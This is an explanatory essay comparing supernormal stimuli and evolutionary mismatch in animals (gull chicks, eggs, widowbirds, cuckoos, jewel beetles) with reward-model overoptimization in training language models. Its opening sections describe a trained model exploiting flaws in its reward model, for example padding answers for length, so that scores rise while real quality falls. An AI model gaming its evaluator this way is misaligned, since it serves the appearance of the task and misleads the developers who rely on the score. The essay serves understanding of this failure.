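# Supernormal stimuli and evolutionary mismatch compared with reward-model overoptimization

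## The two kinds of failure and the terms needed to compare them

A supernormal stimulus is a cue that draws a stronger response from an animal or person than the natural cue for which the response evolved. Candy is an everyday example. For most of human history, sweetness came from ripe fruit and honey, which supplied energy when it was scarce, so a liking for sweetness led people to eat what was good for them. Candy is much sweeter than fresh fruit and available at any time. It still tastes good to someone who keeps eating after hunger has passed, even though eating more brings no further benefit and may harm their health over the years.

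Reward-model overoptimization is a failure in the training of language models, the AI systems that write text in reply to a prompt. Because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, developers train a second neural network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers people would choose. They then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The answers get better at first, but if the adjustment goes on long enough, the score can keep rising while readers find the answers worse. For example, if raters usually chose the longer of two answers because it contained more of what they had asked for, the reward model may give credit for length itself, and further training then produces long, repetitive answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists length bias among the unexpected difficulties of this training method.

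Researchers in several fields have noted the resemblance between such cases. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, list diet, where sweetness is a proxy for nutrition and health, in the same table as monetary policy, exam scores and the objective functions of AI systems, and argue that one mechanism underlies them all. Biologists and machine-learning researchers use different vocabularies, so such a claim needs terms that apply to both a bird's egg and a chatbot's answer.

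### Goal, proxy and evaluator

The *goal* is what a signal ought to track. For an evolved preference, the goal is reproductive success, or health if we are considering the eater's own interest. For a language model, it is the considered judgement of the people who rate its answers. The *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the goal, such as sweetness or a reward-model score. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines two functions over the possible states s of a system. G(s) is the value of a state by the true goal, and M(s) is its value by the proxy. Whoever chooses among the states does not know G well enough to act on it, and so accepts those in which M(s) reaches some threshold c. For the eater, s is a food, G is its effect on the body and M is its sweetness. For the developer, s is an answer, G is what readers would think of it on reflection and M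 is its reward-model score.

Natural selection has no intentions, so talk of an evolutionary goal is shorthand. John and colleagues give the example of a peahen, which may act as if to maximize her offspring's fitness without having that aim in mind. Biologists call this way of describing behaviour teleonomic. Whether a trait counts as a failure also depends on the goal chosen. A taste for sugar could damage health after middle age without changing the number of surviving children, so it would fail by the standard of health but not by that of reproduction. The goal is similarly ambiguous for reward models. A rater's choice after a quick reading is already a proxy for that rater's considered judgement, so the reward-model score is a proxy for a proxy.

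The *evaluator* is whatever turns a stimulus or an output into a response or a score. For sweets it consists of the taste receptors and the brain circuits behind them, and for a language model it is the reward model. Each responds to features that accompanied the goal in the cases that shaped it, rather than to the goal itself. Those cases make up its *calibration range*. For sweets they are the foods that ancestral populations ate, and for a language model they are the answers that people compared to produce the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of wind-speed instruments, which may read too low in winds faster than they were designed for. They also describe how an analyst who fits a simple curve to data from a narrow region can leave out terms that are too small to notice there but may dominate farther out.

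Errors inside the calibration range led to fewer surviving children or a larger training loss, so they tended to shrink. Nothing corrected errors outside it, because the stimuli that would have exposed them never occurred. A stimulus can fall outside the range without being extreme in any one respect. For example, an answer of ordinary length and tone may combine features that never appeared together in any training answer.

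*Optimization pressure* is how hard a process searches for whatever scores highest on the proxy. In the formal picture, it increases with the threshold c. Accepting the better-scoring half of all states is light pressure, and accepting only the top one in a million is heavy. A light search mostly finds familiar cases because they are common. A hard search finds rare cases, some of which score well only because the evaluator overrates them. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that the importance of the problem depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy.

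The name for the problem, *Goodhart's law*, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and by 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. The British economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a paper that year for a conference in Sydney that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the paper in 1976, identifies it as the first reference to the law. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes Goodhart calling the remark "a throwaway line in a speech". The wording most people now cite comes from the anthropologist Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, an essay on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

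Both wordings assume that somebody sets a target, which a nesting bird doesn't do. Manheim and Garrabrant focus instead on optimization pressure, under which the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapses, and they count evolutionary selection as one form of that pressure. This makes their version easier to apply to animals, although it still refers to a goal that the optimizer intends.

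### Exaggerated cues and changed environments

*Evolutionary mismatch* is harm from a trait that was adaptive in past environments but is not in the present one. People often apply this term and "supernormal stimulus" to the same examples, but a supernormal stimulus is an exaggerated cue, while a mismatch results from a changed environment, and either can occur without the other. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen offered birds dummy eggs that were larger and more boldly marked than any of their own, but left their habitat otherwise unchanged. Exaggerated cues also occur without human involvement. A cuckoo chick in a reed warbler's nest begs with a call that resembles the calls of a whole brood, and the warblers work to feed it, although cuckoos have long been part of the environment in which warblers evolved.

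A songbird might start to breed when the days reach a certain length, so that its chicks hatch when caterpillars are plentiful. If the climate warms and the caterpillars come two weeks earlier, the chicks go hungry. The day length that triggers breeding is the same as before, and the bird responds to it with normal strength. Only the connection between day length and food has changed, so this is mismatch without a supernormal stimulus. The stimulus is still within the calibration range, but the proxy no longer goes with the goal there.

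Sweets involve both a supernormal stimulus and evolutionary mismatch. Their concentrated sugar is an exaggerated cue, and a cheap supply that takes almost no physical effort to obtain is a changed environment. Overeating ordinary fruit because shops now stock it all year would be an example of mismatch alone.

Supernormal stimuli and mismatch also require different evidence. To identify a supernormal stimulus, an experimenter offers the natural and exaggerated versions and compares the responses. A strong response to an exaggerated cue is not by itself evidence of harm, so to establish mismatch, a researcher has to show that the response now reduces survival, reproduction or health, and that it did not do so before.

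### How developers make a reward model and optimize against it

Lambert divides the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into three steps: training a language model that can follow users' questions, collecting human preferences to train a reward model, and optimizing the language model against that reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Where a program can check an answer, developers can reward correctness directly. A learned reward model matters most for qualities that are hard to check this way, such as tone, helpfulness or style.

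The first step produces the starting *policy*. A policy is a language model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, in which some responses are likely and most strings of words are all but impossible. Developers sample two responses to the same prompt from this distribution, and the two usually differ because sampling is random. The reward model's calibration range therefore centres on the kind of response the starting policy tends to write.

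A person then reads both responses and marks the better one. Raters who would disagree about whether an answer deserves six or seven out of ten can still agree about which of two answers is better, and choosing is quick. The result is a list of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response.

To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a single number r and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two such numbers:

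P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_a − r_b)))

If a and b have equal scores, the formula predicts that raters choose each half the time. If a scores one point higher, it predicts that they choose a about 73 per cent of the time, and with a two-point lead about 88 per cent. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Reward-model scores therefore have no natural zero, and researchers commonly shift the scale so that the starting policy averages zero. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) divide the difference in scores by a constant β. A larger β represents noisier raters, whose choices depend less on how much better one answer is.

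The reward model is usually a language model with an added output that produces one number instead of the next word. It scores both responses in each pair, and the training loss is −ln P for the response the rater chose. The loss is 0.31 if the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one and 1.31 if it scores one point below. Training changes the network's weights to lower the average loss over all pairs. Because the scores come from a network rather than a table of past results, the reward model can also score responses that no person has compared, and the later steps depend on this.

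The formula assumes that one number per response accounts for every choice. If raters choose a over b three times in four, and b over c three times in four, the formula implies that they choose a over c nine times in ten, whatever they actually choose. It cannot represent a group of raters who favour a over b, b over c, and c over a. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) traces the Elo ratings of competitive games to the same model and warns that its known problems could affect learning from preferences.

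Developers can use a reward model for optimization in two ways. One is reinforcement learning, in which the policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make responses with better-than-expected scores more probable. This cycle repeats many times. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats each round as a single step, with one prompt, one whole response and one reward. It describes two common algorithms. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) limits how far the policy moves at each update, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) draws several responses to the same prompt to estimate how much better than usual each one is.

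The other way is *best-of-n*, which leaves the policy's weights unchanged. The developer draws n responses to the prompt, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. The choice of n directly sets the optimization pressure.

*Overoptimization* is the regime in which the proxy score keeps rising while performance on the goal falls. To observe it, researchers need to measure the goal throughout optimization, and collecting that many human judgements is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaces the human raters with a large, fixed reward model, whose score, the *gold reward*, is defined as true quality. This gold model labels pairs of responses, and a second, usually smaller reward model learns from those labels. The researchers then optimize against the second model while recording the gold reward.

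### Measuring how far a policy has moved

Researchers usually track the amount of optimization by the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the trained policy and the starting one. For each response y, take the ratio of its new probability π(y) to its old probability π₀(y), take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the responses that the new policy writes:

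KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln(π(y) / π₀(y))

KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero only if the two policies are identical. Suppose the starting policy gives four possible answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training rules out the second and third, which together held half of the probability, and leaves the other two in their old proportion, at 0.8 and 0.2. Each remaining answer is now twice as likely, so the logarithm of the ratio is ln 2 for both. The average is therefore also ln 2, and the policy has moved about 0.69 nats. For any number of possible answers, a policy that keeps only half of the starting probability mass, in proportion, has moved ln 2 nats. One that keeps a quarter has moved twice as far, and one that keeps a thousandth has moved about 6.9 nats.

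For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the exact formula ln n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be the share of the starting policy's responses that score below a given response. Once drawn, that response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score below it, which happens with probability u^(n−1). It can be any of the n draws, so selection multiplies its probability by n·u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that factor over the winners is ln n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 2 this is only 0.19 nats, less than the ln 2 of the example above, because a poor answer can still beat a worse one, so best-of-two does not simply cut off the lower half. For n = 1,000 it is about 5.9 nats.

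KL divergence can also serve as a limit. Aouad and colleagues write the developer's problem as a search for the policy with the highest expected proxy score among all policies within K nats of the starting policy. Many developers instead reduce the reward during training by a penalty proportional to the divergence. In both cases, KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but not in which direction. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without improving any score, and that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour a great deal. They conclude that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between different methods.

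### The parts to compare

Both systems have an evaluator and a calibration range, the set of inputs that shaped it. For supernormal stimuli, the evaluator is a sensory system that natural selection altered over many generations, and its calibration range is the foods, eggs or mates that the animal's ancestors met. For reward-model overoptimization, the evaluator is a network that developers fitted to raters' choices between pairs of responses, and its calibration range is the pairs those raters saw.

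The next part is the process that searches for high scores. For the language model this is reinforcement learning or best-of-n, run by the same people who trained the evaluator. In the animal and human cases it is harder to identify. A gull does not design eggs, and the search may be done by an experimenter, by a parasite's own evolution, or by a confectioner who tries different recipes and keeps the one that sells. The last part is whatever limits the search. For an eater, the limits may include fullness, price and the knowledge that sugar is harmful. For a lineage of animals, they may include the loss of offspring among those that respond badly. For a language model, they are a KL budget or penalty, the number of responses the developer can sample, and the decision to stop training.

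## How evolved detectors respond beyond the natural range

Animals often respond to one or two features of an object and ignore the rest. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, called these features sign stimuli. In his tests, male three-spined sticklebacks, small fish whose bellies turn red in the breeding season, attacked crude models with a red underside much more intensely than lifelike models without one. David Lack found that a territorial robin would attack a tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a spotted brown breast.

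In the wild, a red belly near a stickleback's nest usually belongs to a rival, so redness is a good proxy for a rival. But an evaluator that depends on so few features could respond in almost any way to a stimulus with more of a feature than any it was calibrated on. Ethologists, the biologists who study behaviour as a product of evolution, explored this by making such stimuli and counting the responses.

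### Gull chicks and the striped rod

An adult herring gull has a yellow bill with a red spot near the tip of the lower half. When a hungry chick pecks at the spot, the parent regurgitates food. In 1937 the ornithologist Friedrich Goethe showed chicks two stuffed gull heads, one in natural colours and one with its spot painted yellow. Two chicks that had hatched in a nest pecked 66 times at the red spot and 26 times at the other head. Tinbergen considered this proof that the spot mattered. He then used cardboard heads whose yellow bills had patches of various colours in various places to test whether other colours and positions would work as well.

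In the data Tinbergen published in 1948, chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although textbooks often cite his experiment as evidence that they prefer red. He later blamed this on having shown the red-patched model more often than the others and adjusted the figures, but he never ran the corrected experiment. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of the Leiden biologist Carel ten Cate, recalls that Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved to Oxford. Ten Cate noticed the discrepancies in them and discussed these in his lectures, and some of his students suggested repeating the experiment.

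ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, ran it both ways with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the rest, as Tinbergen had, it was not the favourite. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the others kept their previous order. The chicks had lost interest in the red model disproportionately when they saw it more often, so Tinbergen's explanation was correct and his adjusted figures were a reasonable match for the real ones. The replication did not vindicate the way he reported the work. In a companion essay, ten Cate traced how Tinbergen's later accounts of when and how he had done the experiment, and of its outcome, drifted away from the data.

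The best-known supernormal stimulus came from a study by Tinbergen and Perdeck, published in 1950. They altered one feature of a model gull's head at a time and counted the pecks of newly hatched chicks. Models with a long, narrow bill drew more pecks than ordinary ones. The chicks responded most strongly to a thin red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, even though the rod hardly resembled a gull.

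Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested the rod on a close relative of the herring gull that also has a red spot on its bill. In one experiment, 31 chicks from an incubator pecked on average 21.7 times in 30 seconds at the rod and 17.1 times at a cardboard head. Two further experiments separated the four features that distinguish the rod from a gull's bill: stripes, red colour, length and thinness. Ross-Smith added a single feature to the ordinary model head in one experiment and three of the four in the other.

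| Feature | Pecks per 30 s when it was the only one added | Pecks per 30 s when it was the only one missing |
|---|---|---|
| White stripes | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 17.6 |
| Double length | 11.1 | 18.9 |
| Thinness | 10.5 | 22.3 |
| *For comparison: ordinary head* | 10.4 | 20.1 |
| *For comparison: striped rod* | 20.9 | 22.0 |

Adding the stripes alone raised pecking more than adding any other single feature, and leaving them out lowered it the most. Length and thinness made no significant difference on their own.

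The rod's advantage over the ordinary head was about 27 per cent in the first experiment, 100 per cent in the second and 9 per cent in the third, where it was not statistically significant. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks in the third experiment, who saw mostly very attractive models, had become more ready to peck at anything. A single figure for the strength of a supernormal stimulus is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what else the animals saw.

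The effect also held only within a limited range. When Ross-Smith offered chicks rods of different thickness, the pecking rate rose from 13.3 at a diameter of 1 mm to 18.6 at 3 mm and 4.5 mm, then fell to 15.7 at 12 mm. Chicks strongly preferred a red strip with three white stripes to a plain one, but they did not consistently prefer stripes along the whole length to three at the end.

It is unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that a chick crouching in the nest would first see its parent's bill from below, where the spot looks long and thin. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the underside of the head, and it did no better than the side view (16.2 pecks against 17.1). Chicks may instead take the rod for food, because worms and small fish can also be thin, reddish and banded. Ross-Smith found some evidence for this in the chicks' choice of food. She also cites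 Conover and Miller's study of ring-billed gulls, in which chicks called when they saw models resembling a parent's head but were mostly silent with rods, even while pecking at them vigorously. If so, the rod would be activating a second evaluator, with food as its goal, that also controls pecking, rather than exaggerating the parent.

These experiments recorded only pecks, so they did not measure any cost to fitness. Ross-Smith notes that a bill that provoked too much pecking might waste a chick's energy and distract it from the food, but this remains a conjecture.

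### Eggs, tails and leg bands

Many ground-nesting birds will roll an egg back into the nest if they find it on the rim, so researchers can easily offer them a choice of eggs. In *The Study of Instinct* (1951), Tinbergen reported that an oystercatcher, a wading bird, preferred a herring gull's egg to its own, and a giant dummy to both. Oystercatchers also chose a clutch of five eggs over their normal three. Plovers that normally sit on light brown eggs with darker speckles preferred white dummies with black spots when Koehler and Zagarus tested them in the 1930s.

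Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent published the most thorough work of this kind, on herring gulls, in 1982. They placed two dummies on the rim of the nest and recorded which one the gull retrieved first. They also swapped the positions, because a gull may favour one side of its nest whatever lies there. The gulls preferred larger dummies to eggs of normal size, speckled ones to plain ones, and green to the brownish colour of real eggs. In *The Geometry of Stimulus Control*, Ghirlanda and Enquist highlight a series in shades of grey, in which the gulls consistently chose the lighter of two dummies, except that they did not reliably prefer a white one to darker shades.

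These experiments also measured only preference. An oystercatcher that sat on a giant egg and neglected its own would presumably lose its own eggs, but the experimenters did not leave the dummies in place and count the chicks that hatched.

Reproduction can be measured more directly in the long-tailed widowbird of East Africa, because females nest in the territory of the male they mate with. The male is about the size of a sparrow, and in the breeding season his tail is about half a metre long. For *Female choice selects for extreme tail length in a widowbird* (1982), Malte Andersson caught 36 males in Kenya and divided them into four groups. He cut the tails of one group to about 14 cm and glued the cut feathers onto the tails of another, lengthening them by about 25 cm on average. He cut the third group's tails and glued them back on at their original length, to check for effects of the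 procedure itself, and left the fourth group alone. The males with lengthened tails then gained more new nests than the others. Males with shortened tails did not lose their territories, so the difference was probably due to female choice rather than fights between males.

Andersson's experiment measured one part of fitness, the number of mates a male obtained. It did not measure whether the females, which were responding to the tail as a signal, raised fewer young with males whose tails were artificially long. Over a longer period, such a tail might also use more of a male's energy or expose him to more predators. The result shows that the females' preference extends beyond the natural tail length, but not that this preference harms them.

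In choice tests in the early 1980s, Nancy Burley found that the coloured plastic leg bands researchers use to tell zebra finches apart affected which birds the opposite sex preferred. Females spent more time near males with red bands and less time near males with green ones, while males preferred females with black bands. Male zebra finches have red bills, so a red band could act as an extra patch of an attractive colour. In later breeding experiments, Burley reported that red-banded males raised more young than males with unattractive band colours, and that the red-banded males' mates put more work into caring for the offspring.

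For many years this was a standard example of how an arbitrary ornament can affect fitness, but it has not held up well. Wang, Forstmeier and colleagues (2018), in *Irreproducible text-book “knowledge”*, combined eight experiments on 730 banded finches from four captive populations and found that band colour explained none of the variation in reproductive success. Their sample was larger than those of all the clearly supportive studies combined. They also found signs of selective reporting in the earlier literature, where the effect shrank towards zero as samples grew. Burley's work is unusual because she measured offspring as well as choice, but others failed to reproduce the fitness effect she reported.

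### Why the response overshoots

No two eggs look exactly alike, so a bird that responded only to eggs identical to those it or its ancestors had seen would hardly ever respond. Animals instead generalize, responding to a new stimulus according to how closely it resembles familiar ones. A generalization gradient plots the strength of the response against some property of the stimulus, such as size or colour.

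O'Connor (2015), in *Evolving to Generalize*, uses a simple model to examine a drawback of generalizing. A learner meets situations arranged along a line, so that neighbouring situations are similar. Each situation has one best action, and actions that are nearly right earn nearly the full reward. When an action succeeds, a learner that does not generalize becomes more likely to repeat it only in that situation, while a generalizing learner also becomes more likely to repeat it in neighbouring ones. The learner that does not generalize does better in the long run because it can settle on the exact action for every situation. The generalizing learner can do better early on because each success also teaches it something about situations it has not yet met. O'Connor shows that generalization can evolve if the model counts the rewards animals get while still learning. Her model deals with learning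 during a lifetime, but an inherited detector involves a similar tradeoff between precision and coverage.

The shape of the gradient determines whether the response overshoots. Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003), in *A century of generalization*, reviewed experiments by ethologists and psychologists on animals from insects to humans and distinguished two kinds of stimulus dimension. Along the first kind, such as the wavelength of light, a change redistributes a constant amount of stimulation among the receptors, so that some become more active and others less. The gradient is roughly bell-shaped, with a peak close to the familiar stimulus, and the response there is not much stronger than the response to the familiar stimulus. Along intensity dimensions, such as the loudness of a sound or the brightness of a light, an increase raises the total amount of stimulation. The gradient is often monotonic,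 meaning it keeps rising in one direction, and some novel stimuli draw a considerably stronger response than any familiar one. The pattern was largely the same across senses and tasks, and for learned and inherited responses.

Intensity can have this effect because of how a detector may compare stimuli. In the model of Ghirlanda and Enquist, a stimulus is a list of numbers, one for the activity of each receptor. The overlap between two stimuli a and b is the sum of the products of these activities:

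a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_N b_N

Suppose an eye has only two receptors, and a familiar egg produces activities of 0.4 and 0.2. The overlap of this egg with itself is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20. A brighter egg that produces 0.8 and 0.4 has an overlap of 0.32 + 0.08 = 0.40 with the familiar egg, which is twice as much. Complete darkness produces no activity, so its overlap is zero. The brighter egg and darkness are the same geometric distance from the familiar egg. A detector based on distance would therefore respond equally to both and most strongly to the familiar egg, while a detector based on overlap responds more to the brighter egg than to the familiar one.

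Experience with unrewarded stimuli can reverse the direction. Ghirlanda and Enquist let the response depend on the overlap of a stimulus s with a rewarded stimulus s⁺, minus its overlap with an unrewarded stimulus s⁻:

d(s) = s·s⁺ − s·s⁻

d(s) rises at a constant rate along the straight line from s⁻ through s⁺ and beyond, so the predicted response is always stronger beyond s⁺ than at s⁺ itself. Huff, Sherman and Cohn (1975) found a similar pattern in rats. They rewarded one group for responding to a noise of 78 decibels but not to one of 87, and did the opposite with another group. In both groups the response rose from the unrewarded noise to the rewarded one and continued to rise beyond it, so the rats rewarded for the quieter noise responded even more to noises below 78 decibels. Whether greater intensity strengthens or weakens the response therefore depends on the distinction the evaluator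 had to learn.

The rise cannot continue indefinitely because receptor activity has an upper limit. Ghirlanda and Enquist also point out that their prediction is for an idealized animal in which only two stimuli matter, while real animals are influenced by many other experiences, both learned and inherited. Such influences may explain why the gulls did not reliably prefer the white egg.

Even on dimensions that only rearrange stimulation, the peak of the response can move a little, which psychologists call peak shift. In a 1959 experiment, Hanson rewarded pigeons for pecking at a disc lit with yellow-green light of 550 nm, but not when the wavelength was slightly longer. Afterwards the pigeons pecked most at wavelengths shorter than 550 nm. Kenneth Spence had explained such results in the 1930s by assuming that reward creates excitation and its absence creates inhibition, that each is strongest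 at the stimulus used in training and weakens with distance from it, and that the response is the difference between the two.

To work through an example, let the rewarded stimulus lie at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1. Let both hills be Gaussian curves of width 1, with the inhibitory one half as high:

r(x) = exp(−x²/2) − ½ · exp(−(x + 1)²/2)

At the rewarded stimulus (x = 0), the excitation is 1, the inhibition is 0.303, and the response is 0.697. A small step to the right barely reduces the excitation, because the excitation curve is nearly flat at its peak, but it noticeably reduces the inhibition, because the inhibition curve is steep there. The response therefore rises, reaching its maximum of 0.741 at about x = 0.29, some 6 per cent above its value at 0. Further to the right, the loss of excitation outweighs the fall in inhibition. The response is back to its value at 0 by x = 0.6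 and is only 0.13 at x = 2. If the unrewarded stimulus were farther away, at −2, the peak would move by only 0.11 and the gain would be less than 1 per cent.

Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) find no difference in principle between peak shift and supernormal responses. In an evolved detector, the hill of inhibition represents stimuli that the animal's ancestors did worse by responding to, such as a stone on the rim of a nest or a male of another species. If an evolved response followed the curve in the example, the best stimulus would be only slightly beyond the natural one and would draw only a slightly stronger response. The response to the rod, which drew twice as many pecks as an ordinary head, and the oystercatcher's response to the giant egg are much larger effects, and they fit the rising gradients of intensity dimensions better. Size may behave like intensity because a larger egg stimulates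 more of the eye.

### One-sided selection and hidden preferences

These accounts explain how an overshoot arises but not why natural selection leaves it uncorrected. John Staddon (1975), in *A note on the evolutionary significance of “supernormal” stimuli*, proposed that selection often acts on only one side of a preference. A gull, for example, may find round objects of various sizes near its nest. Those much smaller than an egg are mostly pebbles or other things not worth sitting on, and gulls that retrieve them waste time they could spend on their own eggs. Objects that look like eggs but are much larger than any gull's egg almost never turn up. Gulls that would ignore such objects, treat them like normal eggs or prefer them therefore all leave the same number of chicks, so selection acts against a preference for objects that are too small but not against one for objects that are too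 large.

This argument alone does not predict an overshoot, because an unconstrained preference could as easily fall as rise above the natural range. The direction comes from how the detector generalizes. If its response increases from pebble to egg because it is sensitive to the amount of stimulation, the simplest continuation is a further increase. Staddon himself drew the parallel with peak shift. The argument also implies that overshoot should be weak or absent where animals regularly met stimuli that were too extreme and were harmed by responding to them. This is hard to test, since biologists can rarely find out which stimuli an animal's ancestors met and how much responding harmed them.

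In *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses*, Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak (1993) simulated the evolution of mate recognition. Each simulated female was a small neural network with a grid of receptors and a single output, which represented her readiness to accept a male. Enquist and Arak kept the networks that best distinguished patterns representing males of their own species from other patterns, copied them with small random changes, and repeated the process for many generations. The resulting networks recognized the right males, but they also responded more strongly to some patterns that no male had ever shown. When the male patterns could evolve as well, they changed in the direction of these preferences and became exaggerated. The networks had not been selected to prefer exaggeration, and training similarly does not directly determine how a reward model scores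 an answer unlike any that raters compared.

Biologists call such biases hidden preferences because nobody can observe them until the right stimulus appears. Ross-Smith reviews several examples of animals responding to a trait that their own species lacks. Female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males that experimenters have given a crest like that of related species. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head*, Hailman tested laughing gull chicks with Tinbergen and Perdeck's method. Laughing gulls have no spot on the bill, but the chicks pecked at the spot as well as the bill tip on a model of a herring gull.

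In *An exaggerated preference for simple neural network models of signal evolution?* (1995), Marian Stamp Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected that networks with so few units are a poor substitute for an animal's brain, and that a bias in them therefore need not occur in a bird. The preference may also depend on the choice of training patterns. If the wrong males mostly have shorter tails than the right ones, the modeller has built in one-sided selection, and we should expect a preference for longer tails. It might not appear if the wrong males included both shorter and longer tails. The simulations are therefore good evidence that exaggerated preferences can arise without being useful, but weak evidence about how often this happens in nature. Ghirlanda and Enquist say that one advantage of their overlap model over neural networks is that it gives an intuitive understanding of what to expect.

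Another objection is that some supposedly accidental preferences may be useful in another context. Carotenoids are red and orange pigments that many animals need for their health but can get only from food. A female fish that is attracted to red because red items are nutritious may also prefer red males, whether or not the males of her species are red. Her response to a red male would be a side effect of a working food detector. This explanation is hard to separate from an accident of the nervous system. Ross-Smith's chicks chose food that shared some properties with the striped rod, which supports the idea of a preference that evolved for food, but she concludes that her experiments could not rule out an accident.

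### Where exaggeration fails

An animal's preference for a feature may depend on the other features it appears with. In *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals*, Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues (2024) hatched domestic chicks in darkness and then placed each one between two screens. One screen showed a single large square and the other showed five small squares with the same total area. The researchers expected the chicks to approach the large square, because a hen is larger than a sibling. When the squares were red, 35 of the 46 chicks that made a choice went to the large one first. When the squares were yellow, 22 of 62 chicks stayed in the middle, and more of the others went first to the small squares. The chicks' preference for the larger square therefore depended on colour. The experiment measured only preference, in animals a few hours old.

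Preferences also change with experience. In Ross-Smith's tests with wild-reared chicks, younger chicks responded well to flat cardboard heads. Older chicks responded less to these and pecked more at three-dimensional models and real heads, probably because they had seen more of their parents. An evaluator that continues to learn can thus extend its calibration range, so a stimulus that fools it on the first day may not fool it a week later.

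Exaggerated natural signals can also fail. The cuckoo calls that work so well on reed warblers also work on some birds that cuckoos do not normally parasitize. When Li and Hauber played them to red-winged blackbirds, a North American species, the parents brought food more often. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) expected the same from barn swallows, which common cuckoos parasitize only occasionally, but the calls reduced parental care, as reported in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care*.

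The researchers worked at swallow nests in a reserve in north-eastern China over three breeding seasons, with 17 nests in the first, 28 in the second and up to 48 in the third. A loudspeaker next to the nest played recordings for an hour at a time while a camera recorded how often each parent fed its own chicks. The recordings were of swallow chicks and of cuckoo chicks from the nests of Oriental reed warblers, the cuckoos' usual hosts in the area. In the last season, the researchers also played recordings of a single cuckoo that swallows had raised. For comparison, they filmed an hour with the loudspeaker silent.

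Males fed their chicks less often during both kinds of cuckoo call than during swallow calls or silence. Females fed less often only during the calls of cuckoos from warbler nests. The researchers conclude that the signal is adapted to the cuckoo's common hosts rather than universal. The cuckoo calls were quieter than the swallow calls, at about 62 and 59 decibels compared with 66, which would normally make them less effective, but this cannot easily explain why the males brought less food than during silence. The silent hour always came first, so the parents may have become disturbed or tired by the later hours, although the statistical analysis included the order of the recordings. The calls of the swallow-raised cuckoo came from one bird, which was older than the other recorded chicks and was recorded on a mobile phone because no other recorder was available.

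Tian and colleagues measured feeding rate, which is closer to fitness than a choice between two eggs, but they did not follow the chicks' growth or survival, and a few hours of reduced feeding may not matter to a brood. The result is more informative about the cuckoo's signal, because a cuckoo in a swallow's nest depends on the food its calls bring. If its calls reduce feeding there as they did in the experiment, exaggeration that suits a warbler's hearing is a disadvantage with a swallow.

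## When the environment changes: ecological traps, sugar and engineered media

Researchers removed the exaggerated eggs, bills and tails after their experiments, but people also make such objects for purposes unrelated to animals and leave them where animals find them. In September 1981, near Dongara in Western Australia, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw male jewel beetles of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to mate with beer bottles. The males fly a metre or two above the ground in search of the large, flightless females (Australian Geographic, *Australia’s beer-loving jewel beetle*). In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) suggested that the colour of the glass and the light reflected from small bumps on it attracted the males and then triggered their mating attempts.

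KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes entomologists describing a small test in which they placed four bottles side by side on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the entomologists removed them. The entomologists also found another male still holding on to a bottle while ants bit his genitals.

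The test involved very few beetles and offered them only bottles. Gwynne and Rentz warned that such litter could interfere with the species' mating, but they did not check whether females near the bottles went unmated. The bottles are among the best-known examples of a supernormal stimulus in the wild, and the evidence shows that they strongly attract males. Males plausibly lose time, energy and sometimes their lives as a result, but nobody measured the effect on the population.

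### Traps that nobody designed

Martin Schlaepfer, Michael Runge and Paul Sherman described such cases in general terms in *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (2002). An evolutionary trap, in their terms, is a mismatch that arises when people suddenly alter the environment and animals keep following a cue for where to live, what to eat or when to breed, although it no longer leads to good outcomes. An ecological trap is an evolutionary trap that affects how animals choose their habitat.

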